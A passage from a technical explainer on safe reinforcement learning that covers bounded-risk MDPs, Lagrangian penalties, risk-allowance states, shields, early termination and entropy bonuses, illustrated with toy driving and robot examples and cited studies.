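A run that never reaches the goal contributes 1 to the approximation, however late the failure occurs. A run that reaches it after $n$ steps contributes $1-\gamma^n$, so a slow success counts as a fraction of a failure. The approximation is therefore never below the true failure probability, so any policy that keeps the approximation within the limit also keeps the true probability within it.

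This makes the method somewhat too cautious. Otsubo used $\gamma=0.999$ for the robot. If each step has a cost of 1, a successful run of 16 steps contributes about 0.016, so the 5% limit allows a true failure rate of only about 3.5%. This probably explains most of the gap between the limit and the 3% in the simulation.

If the safe set is empty, the designer may only be able to delay reaching a bad state. The machine that breaks down at any speed has a discounted risk of about 0.009 at low speed and 0.083 at full speed. A penalty on discounted risk therefore favours low speed, but a penalty on the probability of eventual failure would favour neither, because that probability is 1 at both speeds.

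## What changes when a small probability of reaching a bad state is allowed?

On the icy road, no policy satisfies a ban, but the driver can keep the chance of ending in the ditch down to 1%. Even when a safe policy exists, a designer may accept a few failures in return for more reward. The bounded-risk problem sets a limit $\eta$ above zero on the probability of ever reaching a bad state:

$$V_\eta(s)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi\big(s_t\in B\ \text{for some}\ t\big)\le\eta.$$

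Otsubo's failure limit for the robot was of this kind. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the constrained problem, which is an ordinary MDP on the safe set. With a positive limit, deleting states and actions is no longer enough.

### The road with a 2% limit

Take the original road without ice, with $w=0$ and $q=0.05$. The shortcut is worth 8.55 and has a 5% risk, while the long road is worth 8.1 and has none. If the limit is 0.02, a driver who takes the shortcut with probability $\theta$ needs $0.05\,\theta\le0.02$, so $\theta$ can be at most 0.4. The best policy uses the whole allowance and is worth

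$$0.4\times8.55+0.6\times8.1=8.28.$$

No list of forbidden actions produces this policy. Deleting the shortcut leaves a value of 8.1. If the shortcut stays, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and its best policy takes the shortcut every time, with a 5% risk of reaching a bad state.

Judging each state by its lowest possible risk $h$ doesn't work either. If the shortcut leads through the bend, where $h=0.05$, deleting every state with $h$ above 0.02 removes the bend and therefore the shortcut. The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose a road has ten shortcuts in a row, each with a 1% risk and a safe alternative. Each shortcut passes the test, but a driver who takes all ten has a 9.6% chance of failure.

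For a limit $\eta$ up to 0.05, the value at the junction is $8.1+9\eta$, so each extra percentage point of permitted risk adds 0.09. Above 0.05 the limit has no effect, because the original optimal policy already satisfies it.

A positive limit also removes the jump in value at $q=0$. With $\eta=0.02$, the driver may take the shortcut on every trip if $q$ is at most 0.02, and the value rises smoothly from 8.82 to 9 as $q$ falls from 0.02 to zero. A designer who estimates $q$ as zero when it is 0.001 still gets a policy within the limit.

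### Why the best policy may need a coin or a memory

Randomizing raises the best expected return by 0.18 here, because the only deterministic policy within the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state takes the long road. In an ordinary MDP, which has no such limit, randomizing never improves on the best deterministic policy.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that limits on averages can favour a mixture of rare catastrophic behaviour and frequent excessive caution. Suppose a third road has a 2% risk and is worth 8.25. The best policy ignores it, because mixing the other two roads carries the same risk and is worth 8.28. The objection therefore matters little if all failures are equally bad, but it matters more when costs vary in size. On one simulated driving task, an agent with a limit on its average cost stayed just under its budget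 on average but often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. A version that limited the average excess over the budget had much smaller overruns and got only slightly less reward.

The best policy may also need memory. Suppose that at each step a machine can idle safely for no reward, or run at full speed, which earns a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of breaking the machine permanently. The limit is again 0.02 and $\gamma=0.9$. A stationary policy that runs the machine with any positive probability at each step will eventually break it, so the only stationary policy within the limit always idles and earns nothing. Running at full speed for two steps and then idling has a 1.99% risk of breaking the machine and an expected discounted reward of $1+0.9\times0.99\approx1.89$.

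Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute this need for memory to discounting, which reduces the weight of later rewards but not of later breakdowns. A policy therefore does better by using up the permitted risk early.

### Different plans at the same junction

The best action at the junction can depend on where the trip began. With the limit of 0.02 applied to the whole trip, the driver at home has these choices:

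| Policy from home | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bus every time | 7.5 | 0 |
| Drive, then the long road | 7.29 | 0 |
| Drive, then the shortcut | 7.695 | 0.05 |
| Bus with probability 0.6, otherwise drive and take the shortcut | 7.578 | 0.02 |

The last policy is the best one within the limit. A driver following it always takes the shortcut on reaching the junction, whereas a driver who starts at the junction takes the shortcut only 40% of the time.

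Now suppose the driver from home reaches the junction and plans again with the same limit of 0.02. The original plan has a risk of 0.05 from there, which exceeds the limit, so the driver switches to taking the shortcut with probability 0.4. A driver who always replans like this gets 7.481 from home with a risk of 0.008, which is both worse and riskier than taking the bus every time.

Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, give a similar example that limits the variance of travel time instead of the probability of failure. A traveller wants the shortest average journey whose variance is at most 360 squared minutes. The best plan is to drive to an intersection where the traffic conditions become known, then continue through a second intersection if traffic is normal, or take a direct road with an uncertain travel time if it is busy. This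 plan has a variance of 358.5. But once the traveller knows that traffic is busy, the direct road has a variance of 1,124, which exceeds the limit, so a traveller who replans goes through the second intersection in either case. That journey always takes five minutes longer than driving to the second intersection from the start.

Osogami and Morimura prove that such conflicts can't arise if the objective meets a consistency condition, which expected reward does, and if any policy that satisfies the constraint now is sure to satisfy it later. A ban meets the second condition, because a policy with no chance of reaching $B$ from the start has none from any state it might visit. A limit of 0.02 doesn't, because a policy whose risk is 0.02 at home can exceed the limit later, with a risk of 0.05 at the junction that is averaged with zero risk on the bus.

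The original plan is acceptable at the junction if the limit covers all trips from home taken together, because the bus trips use none of the allowance. If nobody at the junction should face more than a 2% risk, the designer has to impose the limit there too. The best policy from home is then to take the bus, which lowers the value by 0.078.

### The right penalty produces a tie

As with a ban, the designer can put a price $\lambda$ on the risk. If some policy has a risk below the limit, then

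$$V_\eta(s)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\Big[V^\pi(s)-\lambda\big(\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{reach }B)-\eta\big)\Big].$$

This equality is called strong duality. At the junction, the inner maximum is $\max(8.55-0.05\lambda,\ 8.1)+0.02\lambda$. It is lowest at $\lambda=9$, where it equals 8.28, the best value the constraint allows.

Strong duality depends on randomisation. On a graph of reward against risk, the long road and the shortcut are two points, and choosing between them at random, with different probabilities, gives every point on the line that joins them. The slope of this line is the Lagrange multiplier, 9. Without randomisation, the best value within the limit would be 8.1, and no multiplier would give that value.

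Although the price gives the correct value, it doesn't determine the policy. The driver enters the ditch one step after the choice, so a price of 9 on the probability is the same as an entry penalty of 10:

| Entry penalty | Best policy of the penalised problem | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Shortcut every time | 0.05 |
| Exactly 10 | Any mixture of the two roads | 0 to 0.05 |
| Above 10 | Long road every time | 0 |

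With a penalty of exactly 10, the two roads tie, so a program that solves the penalised problem can return any mixture of them. A policy that takes the shortcut more than 40% of the time breaks the limit, and one that takes it less often gives up reward unnecessarily. The tie occurs at the same penalty for every limit between 0 and 0.05, so the penalised problem doesn't determine which mixture the designer wanted. But for a ban, any penalty above the threshold gives the right policy.

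Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example that limits discounted risk. The agent starts in a safe state and can either stay there for no reward or move to a failure state for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit is 0.01. If the agent moves with probability $\theta$, its discounted reward and its discounted risk are both $0.1\,\theta$, so the best choice is $\theta=0.1$, the largest value that keeps the risk within the limit.

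In their example the penalty $p$ comes one step after the reward, which makes the penalised value

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p).$$

At $p=10$ this is zero for every $\theta$. Always moving is then optimal for the penalised problem, although its discounted risk is ten times the limit. Never moving is also optimal, and it earns nothing. At any other penalty, the best policy is one of these two extremes. The calculation assumes that the agent chooses only once. If the agent chooses again at every step with the same probability, the correct $\theta$ is $1/11$, but the tie at $p=10$ remains.

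Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that permit some risk. They add that many algorithms that adjust the penalty during learning simply assume their policies satisfy the risk limit.

### Carrying the risk allowance in the state

Another approach is to add the remaining risk allowance to the state, as Castellano and colleagues do with their damage budget. Each state becomes a pair $(s,x)$, where the allowance $x$ is the highest permitted probability of reaching $B$ from now on. At each step the agent chooses the probabilities $v_a$ of its actions and an allowance $x'(s')$ for every possible next state. The choice must satisfy

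$$\sum_a v_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x'(s')\le x,\qquad h(s')\le x'(s')\le1.$$

Under the first condition, the average allowance can't grow. The second prevents the agent from promising a lower risk than any policy can achieve. Since $h=1$ in a bad state, any chance of entering one uses up part of the allowance.

The driver who starts at the junction has an allowance of 0.02. The track requires an allowance of 0 and the ditch requires 1, so the first condition becomes $0.05\,\theta\le0.02$, as before. The driver at home also starts with 0.02, but can drive with probability 0.4 and assign an allowance of 0.05 to the junction and 0 to the bus. If this driver reaches the junction, the allowance there is 0.05, so the driver may take the shortcut with probability 1. The two drivers are now in different states, $(\text{junction},0.02)$ and $(\text{junction},0.05)$, so they can act differently without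 inconsistency.

The allowance also serves as a memory of the risk already taken. Running at full speed from an allowance of 0.02 requires $0.01+0.99\,x'\le0.02$, where $x'$ is the allowance left if the machine survives, so $x'$ is at most about 0.0101. After a second full-speed run, the allowance is about 0.0001, and the machine then has to idle almost all the time.

With these pairs as states, the problem is an ordinary MDP again, and its value satisfies

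$$V(s,x)=\max_{v,\,x'}\ \sum_a v_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\big(s',x'(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the maximum covers only choices that meet the two conditions. The price is a much larger problem, since the allowance is a continuous number and the agent has to choose one for every possible next state.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead add the cost incurred so far to the state. This lets the designer change the budget after training, and it suits costs that build up gradually. It helps less with a single catastrophe, because every driver who reaches the junction has had no accident and so has the same cost so far, whatever risk the plan assigned to the rest of the trip.

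### A shield with guarantees

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the allowance to build a shield. They first compute an upper bound $\hat h$ on the lowest possible risk $h$, and then let a learning algorithm choose only actions and allowances that meet the two conditions, with $\hat h$ in place of $h$. The bound must also satisfy

$$\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat h(s')\le\hat h(s)$$

in every state outside $B$. This guarantees that the agent always has at least one permitted choice.

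Their first theorem is that every memoryless policy in the shielded problem keeps the probability of reaching $B$ within the limit. To prove this, we can treat the bad states as absorbing. The average allowance never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most $\eta$. A run that has entered $B$ has an allowance of 1, and no allowance is negative, so the probability of having entered $B$ is at most the average allowance, which is at most $\eta$.

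The theorem doesn't require the policy to be good, so it also covers an agent that has barely started to learn. But the limit applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 1%, a thousand training runs can include ten failures on average.

The second theorem is about reward. If $\hat h$ equals $h$, the best policy in the shielded problem solves the bounded-risk problem exactly. This policy can be deterministic and memoryless in the shielded problem because the action now includes the coin toss and the state includes the memory. If $\hat h$ only approximates $h$, the value approaches the optimum as the bound tightens, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

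The icy road, where the lowest possible risk is 0.01, shows why this last condition matters. If the limit is also 0.01, an upper bound on the risk that is even slightly too high, such as 0.0101, makes the problem look infeasible. With a limit of 0.02, a small error does little harm.

Computing $\hat h$ requires the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rewards. In a version of Pacman, the researchers tracked the player and the ghost and ignored the coins, which still left over 100,000 states. They also tested a media-streaming task and four grid worlds with hazards such as bombs and lava, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. They compared their shield with the standard learning algorithm PPO and two methods that learn to satisfy a constraint.

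The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. In all four grid worlds it reached almost the highest possible reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and the difference was larger in the two lava worlds, where the shortest path was too risky and the agent had to find another. The two other constrained methods learned to obey the limits, but neither earned a high reward in every task.

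The comparison favours the shield, because the shielded agent starts with risk information that the other methods must learn. The grid worlds are also a weak test of how well the shield trades risk for reward, since an agent can earn almost the full reward there while obeying the limit. The streaming task involves a real trade-off, and the shielded agent improved there too.

### Why a fixed threshold for each action fails

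Some simpler shields don't track how much of the allowed risk remains. For example, a $\delta$-shield blocks an action if it raises the lowest possible risk by more than a fixed factor. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with three steps and a 0.2 limit on the probability of failure. At each of the first two steps, the agent can move on safely or take an action with a 10% chance of immediate failure. The third step has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure.

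| Choices at the first two steps | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 0.1 | Yes |
| Risky, safe | 0.19 | Yes |
| Safe, risky | 0.19 | Yes |
| Risky, risky | 0.271 | No |

The risky action raises the lowest possible risk from 0.1 to 0.19 at either step, so a fixed threshold must either permit it at both steps or block it at both. Permitting it lets the agent exceed the limit, while blocking it rules out two acceptable policies. Measuring the increase as a difference instead of a factor doesn't help, since the difference is 0.09 at both steps.

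The allowance solves this because the amount left depends on the first choice. An agent that starts safely still has an allowance of 0.2 at the second step, which is enough for the risky action. An agent that has already taken a risk has only about 0.11 left, so it can't choose the second risk with certainty.

Another weakness of a factor is that when the lowest possible risk is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, so the shield blocks every risky action, as a ban would. At the junction, it would never permit the shortcut.

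### Which guarantees a shield can combine

Ideally, a shield would bring every policy within the limit, which Heck and colleagues call strong safety, and leave alone any policy already within it, which they call strong permissiveness. When bad states are banned outright, a shield that blocks exactly the unsafe actions does both. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states in which no shield can do both.

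Suppose a road sends the driver left or right with equal probability, and the probability of ending in the ditch may be at most 0.5. Each side has a safe action and an unsafe action that always leads to the ditch. A policy that takes the unsafe action on only one side ends in the ditch half the time, so a strongly permissive shield must allow it, whichever side that is. But the shield's decision on the left can't depend on what the driver would have done on the right. The shield therefore has to permit the unsafe action on both sides, and a driver who takes it on both sides always ends in the ditch.

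The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this difficulty by requiring more information. Before the road forks, the agent must divide its allowance between the two sides, for instance 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Every policy within the limit corresponds to some division, and no division lets the agent be reckless on both sides. The impossibility result applies to shields that use only the past and the current choice. Such shields are useful because a designer can attach them to an existing agent.

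Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take. It never changes an acceptable policy, but at the fork it allows the reckless action on both sides. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It guarantees safety, but at the fork it blocks the reckless action on both sides, leaving the whole allowance unused.

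"Saturated" shields lie between these two. They are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any additional policy. One permits the reckless action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others let the driver be reckless with probability up to $z$ on the left and $1-z$ on the right. The safety requirement doesn't determine which of these shields to use, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.

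One method, from Heck and colleagues, uses the agent's own behaviour to decide which actions to permit. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then checks each choice the agent has tried to make, and permits it if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow is still within the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. The method can use old records or continue while the agent operates.

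In the second case, the shield may change only between runs. If it could change during a run, it could permit recklessness on whichever side the driver was sent, left or right, since it wouldn't yet permit recklessness on the other side. The reckless driver would then always end up in the ditch.

The researchers tested these shields on small simulated tasks. The table shows two results for an agent that maximises reward and ignores safety, one from managing the power of a battery-run device and one from delivering goods by drone.

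| Shield | Power task, 5% limit: failures | Actions permitted | Drone task, 20% limit: failures | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed threshold on the increase in risk | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built while operating | 4.7% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from records | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

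In both tasks the fixed threshold had no effect, while the shields built from the agent's choices used most of the allowance. The fixed threshold did better in a few other cases, where it stayed within the limit and blocked fewer actions, though it was not guaranteed to. The guaranteed shields need data, and most came close to their final performance after about 40,000 construction steps. All these results assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities.

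### Limits on where the agent is at each moment

A limit can also apply to the probability of being in a state at a particular time. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, study the requirement

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=i)\le d_i\quad\text{for every state } i \text{ and time } t.$$

The intended application is swarms of vehicles. If many vehicles follow the same randomised policy, the probability that a vehicle is in an area is roughly the share of the swarm there, so $d_i$ limits crowding.

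If the agent can leave a bad state, limiting the probability of being there at each time step is weaker than limiting the probability of ever visiting it. For example, an agent that visits the state for one step, chosen uniformly at random from ten, is there with probability 0.1 at each step, yet it visits the state on every run. For a single absorbing bad state, the two limits are the same, because the agent is there at time $t$ exactly when it has entered by then. If there are several bad states, the limit has to apply to their total probability, which the method also permits.

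The usual method of working backwards from the last step fails here because it picks the best action in each state separately, but the states share the limits. For example, if two streets lead into a square that can hold half the swarm, the number of vehicles that may enter from one street depends on the number entering from the other.

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe still work backwards, but at each step they choose the actions for all states together. Any distribution of vehicles within the limits must stay within them after the move. Subject to this condition, they maximise the expected reward for the worst permitted distribution. Each step is a linear programme, and the result is a policy with a guaranteed minimum reward. There may be more than one solution, so they pick the one closest to the unrestricted optimum.

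Because the policy works for any permitted starting distribution, operators can use it without knowing where the vehicles are. This also makes it conservative. If the starting distribution is known, a single linear programme finds the exact best policy for it. This works because the rewards, transitions and limits are all linear in the programme's variables $y_t(s,a)$, the probabilities of being in state $s$ at time $t$ and taking action $a$.

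In El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's example, a swarm of vehicles moves around a three-by-three grid. The area with the highest reward has a limit of 0.5, and the central area has a limit of 0.05. All vehicles start on the side opposite the best area. The unrestricted policy sends 80% of them through the centre at once and gathers the whole swarm in the best area within five steps. The new policy satisfies every limit at every step. They compare its reward with the unrestricted maximum, which doesn't show how close it comes to the best policy within the limits.

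The limits apply to probabilities, so a small swarm can exceed them by chance. With 20 vehicles, a limit of 0.05 corresponds to one vehicle in the centre. If each vehicle is in the centre independently with probability 0.05, two or more are there about 26% of the time.

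## Do learning algorithms find the constrained optimum?

Knowing which policy is optimal doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. The methods so far mostly assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities, while a learner has only its own experience.

On the original road with $q=0.001$ and a penalty of 1,000 for entering the ditch, the long road is best because the penalty exceeds the exact threshold of 990. But until the first accident, the shortcut always leads to the goal, so the learner estimates its value at 9 and the long road's at 8.1. A learner that keeps taking the shortcut has an accident once in a thousand trips on average. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it has no effect on the learner until an accident happens.

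### Ending the episode at a violation

The early-terminated MDP of Sun and colleagues replaces all the bad states with a single end state. For a ban, this gives an ordinary MDP. If the rule is a cost budget, the designer also has to add the running total of costs to the state, because the total determines when the episode ends.

Ending episodes early can make learning cheaper. A learner's regret is the reward it loses over all its episodes compared with using the best policy from the start. In deterministic problems with $H$ steps per episode, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee is $2H|S||A|$. Merging the bad states in $B$ reduces the number of states, so Sun and colleagues conclude that termination improves the worst case by a factor of at least

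$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|B|+1}.$$

With 1,000 states, the factor is about 9.9 if 900 of them are bad, but only about 1.01 if 10 are.

This comparison overstates the advantage of early termination. The lower bound for the original problem comes from an example in which every policy satisfies the constraint, so it doesn't apply to problems with many bad states. A learner in the original problem could also avoid the extra regret by ignoring everything it sees after a violation. The comparison is still useful for pointing out that learning about the bad states wastes effort.

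Early termination also makes exploration harder. An agent that moves at random soon enters a bad state, so it rarely gets far from the start. In the lava maze, the target is at least eight steps away. If a random agent had a 20% chance of touching lava at each step, it would survive eight steps only about 17% of the time.

Sun and colleagues call this problem "limited state visitation". They address it by giving the policy a summary of the last few states, actions and rewards, produced by a recurrent neural network. The maze doesn't require memory, since the current position determines the best move, but the summary still helped a lot when every episode started in the centre. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation to unfamiliar positions.

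They built their method on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In 2021 they compared it with plain TD3 and two methods for constrained problems, running each ten times on an easy maze and a hard one.

| Method | Successful runs, easy maze | Successful runs, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 3 | 1 |
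| Early termination with the summary | 10 | 8 |

Early termination also mattered in the walking tasks, where the constraint is loose. TD3, with or without the summary, learned to move a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid forward when a fall ended the episode, but not without early termination.

Another test used a car that could incur a cost of up to 50 by entering dangerous regions. An agent trained with a budget of zero had lower costs and higher reward than one that kept track of a budget of 50. The larger budget permits every policy that the zero budget permits, so the best reward possible under it is at least as high, and the second agent must have failed to reach it.

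### Constraints as terminations

Sun and colleagues end the episode at the first violation of a ban. A method from 2024 called "constraints as terminations" makes the ending probabilistic, with a higher probability for a more serious violation. If $\delta_k$ is the termination probability at step $k$, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma(1-\delta_k)\Big)r_t\Big],\qquad \delta_k=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\min\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\Big).$$

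Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the agent exceeds limit $i$ at step $k$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability for that limit. A value of 1 makes the constraint "hard", while a lower value lets the agent continue even after a serious violation and learn how to recover.

The objective treats termination as a loss of reward, so the best policy may still violate a limit. Suppose a robot's present and future rewards are worth 100. A violation with a 1% probability of termination reduces this by about 1 on average, so the violation is worthwhile if it adds more reward than that. As with plain absorption, termination makes violations more attractive if the expected future rewards are negative.

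Roboticists use the method for limits that are hard to build into a simulator. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) used it to limit the force between a robot's feet and the ground. They trained one policy to imitate recorded movements, then a second to select which movements the first should make to reach a target. They applied the limit only while training the first policy, but report that the combined system still stayed within it. They tested a humanoid in simulation and a four-legged robot both in simulation and in real life.

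Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to catch a tumbling piece of debris with two arms and stop its rotation. They found a weakness in how the method scales violations. Suppose the spacecraft exceeds a speed limit by up to 0.5 during the approach, but by only 0.01 while holding the debris. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is then about 0.5, so a violation during the hold gets only 2% of the maximum termination probability. The constraint therefore has almost no effect during the hold, which is the phase that requires the most precision.

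They solve this by splitting the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. With a single limit, training failed as they had predicted. In 99.5% of 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the final policy stopped the debris while keeping both arms in contact and breaking no critical limit.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also restricted the actions directly. When the debris is far away, the controller scales down the arm commands so that the spacecraft can't seize the debris and pull it in, whereas a lower reward could only discourage this. In their tests, though, the grasp became unreliable only when they removed both this restriction and a similar adjustment to the rewards.

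### Penalties with an entropy bonus

Many learning algorithms reward the agent for acting randomly, which helps it explore. The usual measure of randomness is the entropy of the policy in each state,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s),$$

which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and $\ln n$ if it picks each of $n$ actions equally often. The agent receives this amount at every step, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ called the temperature.

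With this bonus, no finite penalty is exact. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove this for finite deterministic systems. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/\alpha}},$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the best achievable value after taking $a$, including future entropy bonuses. An exponential is never zero, so even a very bad action keeps a positive probability.

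Suppose the driver's only choice on the trip is at the junction, between taking the long road, worth 8.1, and steering straight into the ditch, worth $-0.9p$. The driver then steers into the ditch with probability $1/(1+e^{(8.1+0.9p)/\alpha})$.

| Penalty $p$ | Probability of the ditch, $\alpha=4$ | Probability of the ditch, $\alpha=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 30 | 0.015% | 1.2% |

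The probability falls quickly as the penalty rises, but it never reaches zero. At a higher temperature, the penalty must be larger to achieve the same level of safety.

The penalised solution can still be made arbitrarily close to the constrained one. Massiani and colleagues prove that for any tolerance there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy takes each unsafe action in a safe state with probability at most that tolerance. The probabilities of the safe actions also come within any chosen distance of their values in the constrained problem with the same entropy bonus. This happens because raising the penalty lowers the values of unsafe actions without limit, while the values of safe actions stay above a fixed bound.

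This tolerance applies to each step, so the risk can build up. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step has about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

After training, designers often use only the most likely action in each state, called the mode of the policy. Above a finite penalty threshold, the mode never enters a bad state, and Massiani and colleagues show that it matches the mode of the optimal policy for the constrained problem. In the table, the most likely action is always the long road. But this constrained problem also includes the entropy bonus, so the mode may earn less reward than the best safe policy without the bonus.

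### Keeping away from the cliff

The bonus draws the agent towards states with many safe actions. In a state with four actions, the entropy can be as high as $\ln4\approx1.39$. If one of them leads over a cliff and the designer removes it, the maximum falls to $\ln3\approx1.10$. At a temperature of 4, this lowers the maximum bonus by about 1.15 per step.

Massiani and colleagues show the effect in a small grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target, the right-hand column. A cliff occupies three squares in the middle of the bottom row, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. With a fence along the cliff, the most likely path moves further from the edge and takes longer as the temperature rises. If entropy is the only reward, the most likely path from the left leads to the top left corner and never reaches the target.

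Without the fence, the agent can fall, and any fixed penalty fails once the temperature is high enough. In this version, an agent that has fallen stays where it is but still receives the full entropy bonus, and it no longer loses 1 per step. Apart from the penalty, falling is therefore as good as reaching the target. If the episode instead ends at a fall, the agent stops receiving the bonus, and in this grid that loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature.

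The researchers also tested whether the extra distance protects an agent from disturbances. They used soft actor-critic to train agents to control a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopper without noise, then added random noise to the agents' most likely actions. The pendulum started upright, and the reward was higher the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Leaning 90 degrees counted as failure. For each temperature, they trained 25 agents and ran each one 100 times at every noise level.

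| Task and largest disturbance | No failure, $\alpha=0.1$ | No failure, $\alpha=0.5$ | No failure, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, 2.0 | 0% | 42% | 61% |
| Hopper, 0 | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 83% |
| Hopper, 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 48% |

The pendulum's commands range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1, so the largest disturbances are as strong as the agent's strongest commands. Higher temperatures helped in both tasks when there was noise, but they also reduced the reward. The pendulum stayed closer to upright, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures some hoppers stood still, which counts as a success in the table because they didn't fall.

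The hopper's results also varied widely between training runs. Massiani and colleagues have no theorem linking entropy to noise resistance and leave this for future work. The entropy bonus moves the solution away from the constrained optimum, which is a drawback for a designer who wants the highest reward without noise. The bonus makes more sense if the real machine will be less precise than the simulation.

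### Values that a neural network can't separate

The exact-penalty theorems assume that the learner can store a separate value for each state. Raising the penalty then lowers the values outside the safe set without affecting those inside it. But a neural network computes all its values from the same parameters, so changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

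Suppose a safe state is worth 10 and a very similar state just outside the safe set is worth −100. If the network's estimates for the two can differ by at most 10, their errors must add up to at least 100. The least-squares fit splits this error equally, giving −40 for the safe state and −50 for the unsafe one. The agent may then avoid the safe state even if the best route passes through it. Learning also spreads the error to earlier states, because each state's estimate depends on the estimates for the states that follow it.

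If the unsafe state is worth −1,000 instead, the errors add up to at least 1,000. So a penalty far above the threshold can do a lot of harm when a network estimates the values, though it does none when they are stored in a table. This may explain some of the excessive caution that researchers report with large penalties. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very high penalty can make learning with function approximators numerically unstable, even though theory suggests choosing the highest possible one.

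Once catastrophes become rare in its stored experience, the network may also lose the low values it has learned. Intrinsic fear addresses this problem.

### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

Most exploration algorithms with theoretical guarantees assume that every state is reachable from every other. They encourage the agent to try unfamiliar actions, which is reasonable only if it can recover from a bad choice. A learner in a simulator can start again after every accident, but a real helicopter can't.

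*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces this assumption with a return condition. An agent recalled at a random time must be able to get home with at least a stated probability. This probability is averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible, and the same return policy has to work for all of them because the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

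Averaging the possible environments into a single model can also be misleading. Suppose a car is behind a gate that either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens the gate half the time, so a driver who keeps pushing is sure to get out eventually, but the real chance of getting out is only one half.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets the return condition is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It uses the averaged model but subtracts an allowance for uncertainty at each step,

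$$\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \bar P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the uncertain transition probability and $\bar P$ its average. At the gate, this allowance is 0.5 per push. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home then satisfies $v=-0.5+0.5+0.5v$, so it is zero, although the true chance is 0.5.

Every policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one, so exploration is safe at the stated level. But the agent may avoid states from which it could have returned often enough. If the best route goes through one of them, the agent never finds it.

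### Stepping in before the accident

A designer who already has a safe but low-reward policy can use it as a backup. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), the backup takes over whenever the learner proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the backup's risk in that state by more than a threshold $\eta$. Comparing risks this way always leaves at least one action available, even in a state where the backup itself is likely to fail.

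The learner treats each intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of $-R$. It can therefore train with any ordinary algorithm in this "absorbing MDP", and the designer removes the interventions afterwards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P(\pi)$ be the discounted probability that a policy $\pi$ triggers an intervention, and let $\tilde V^\pi$ be its value in the absorbing MDP. Wagener and colleagues prove that

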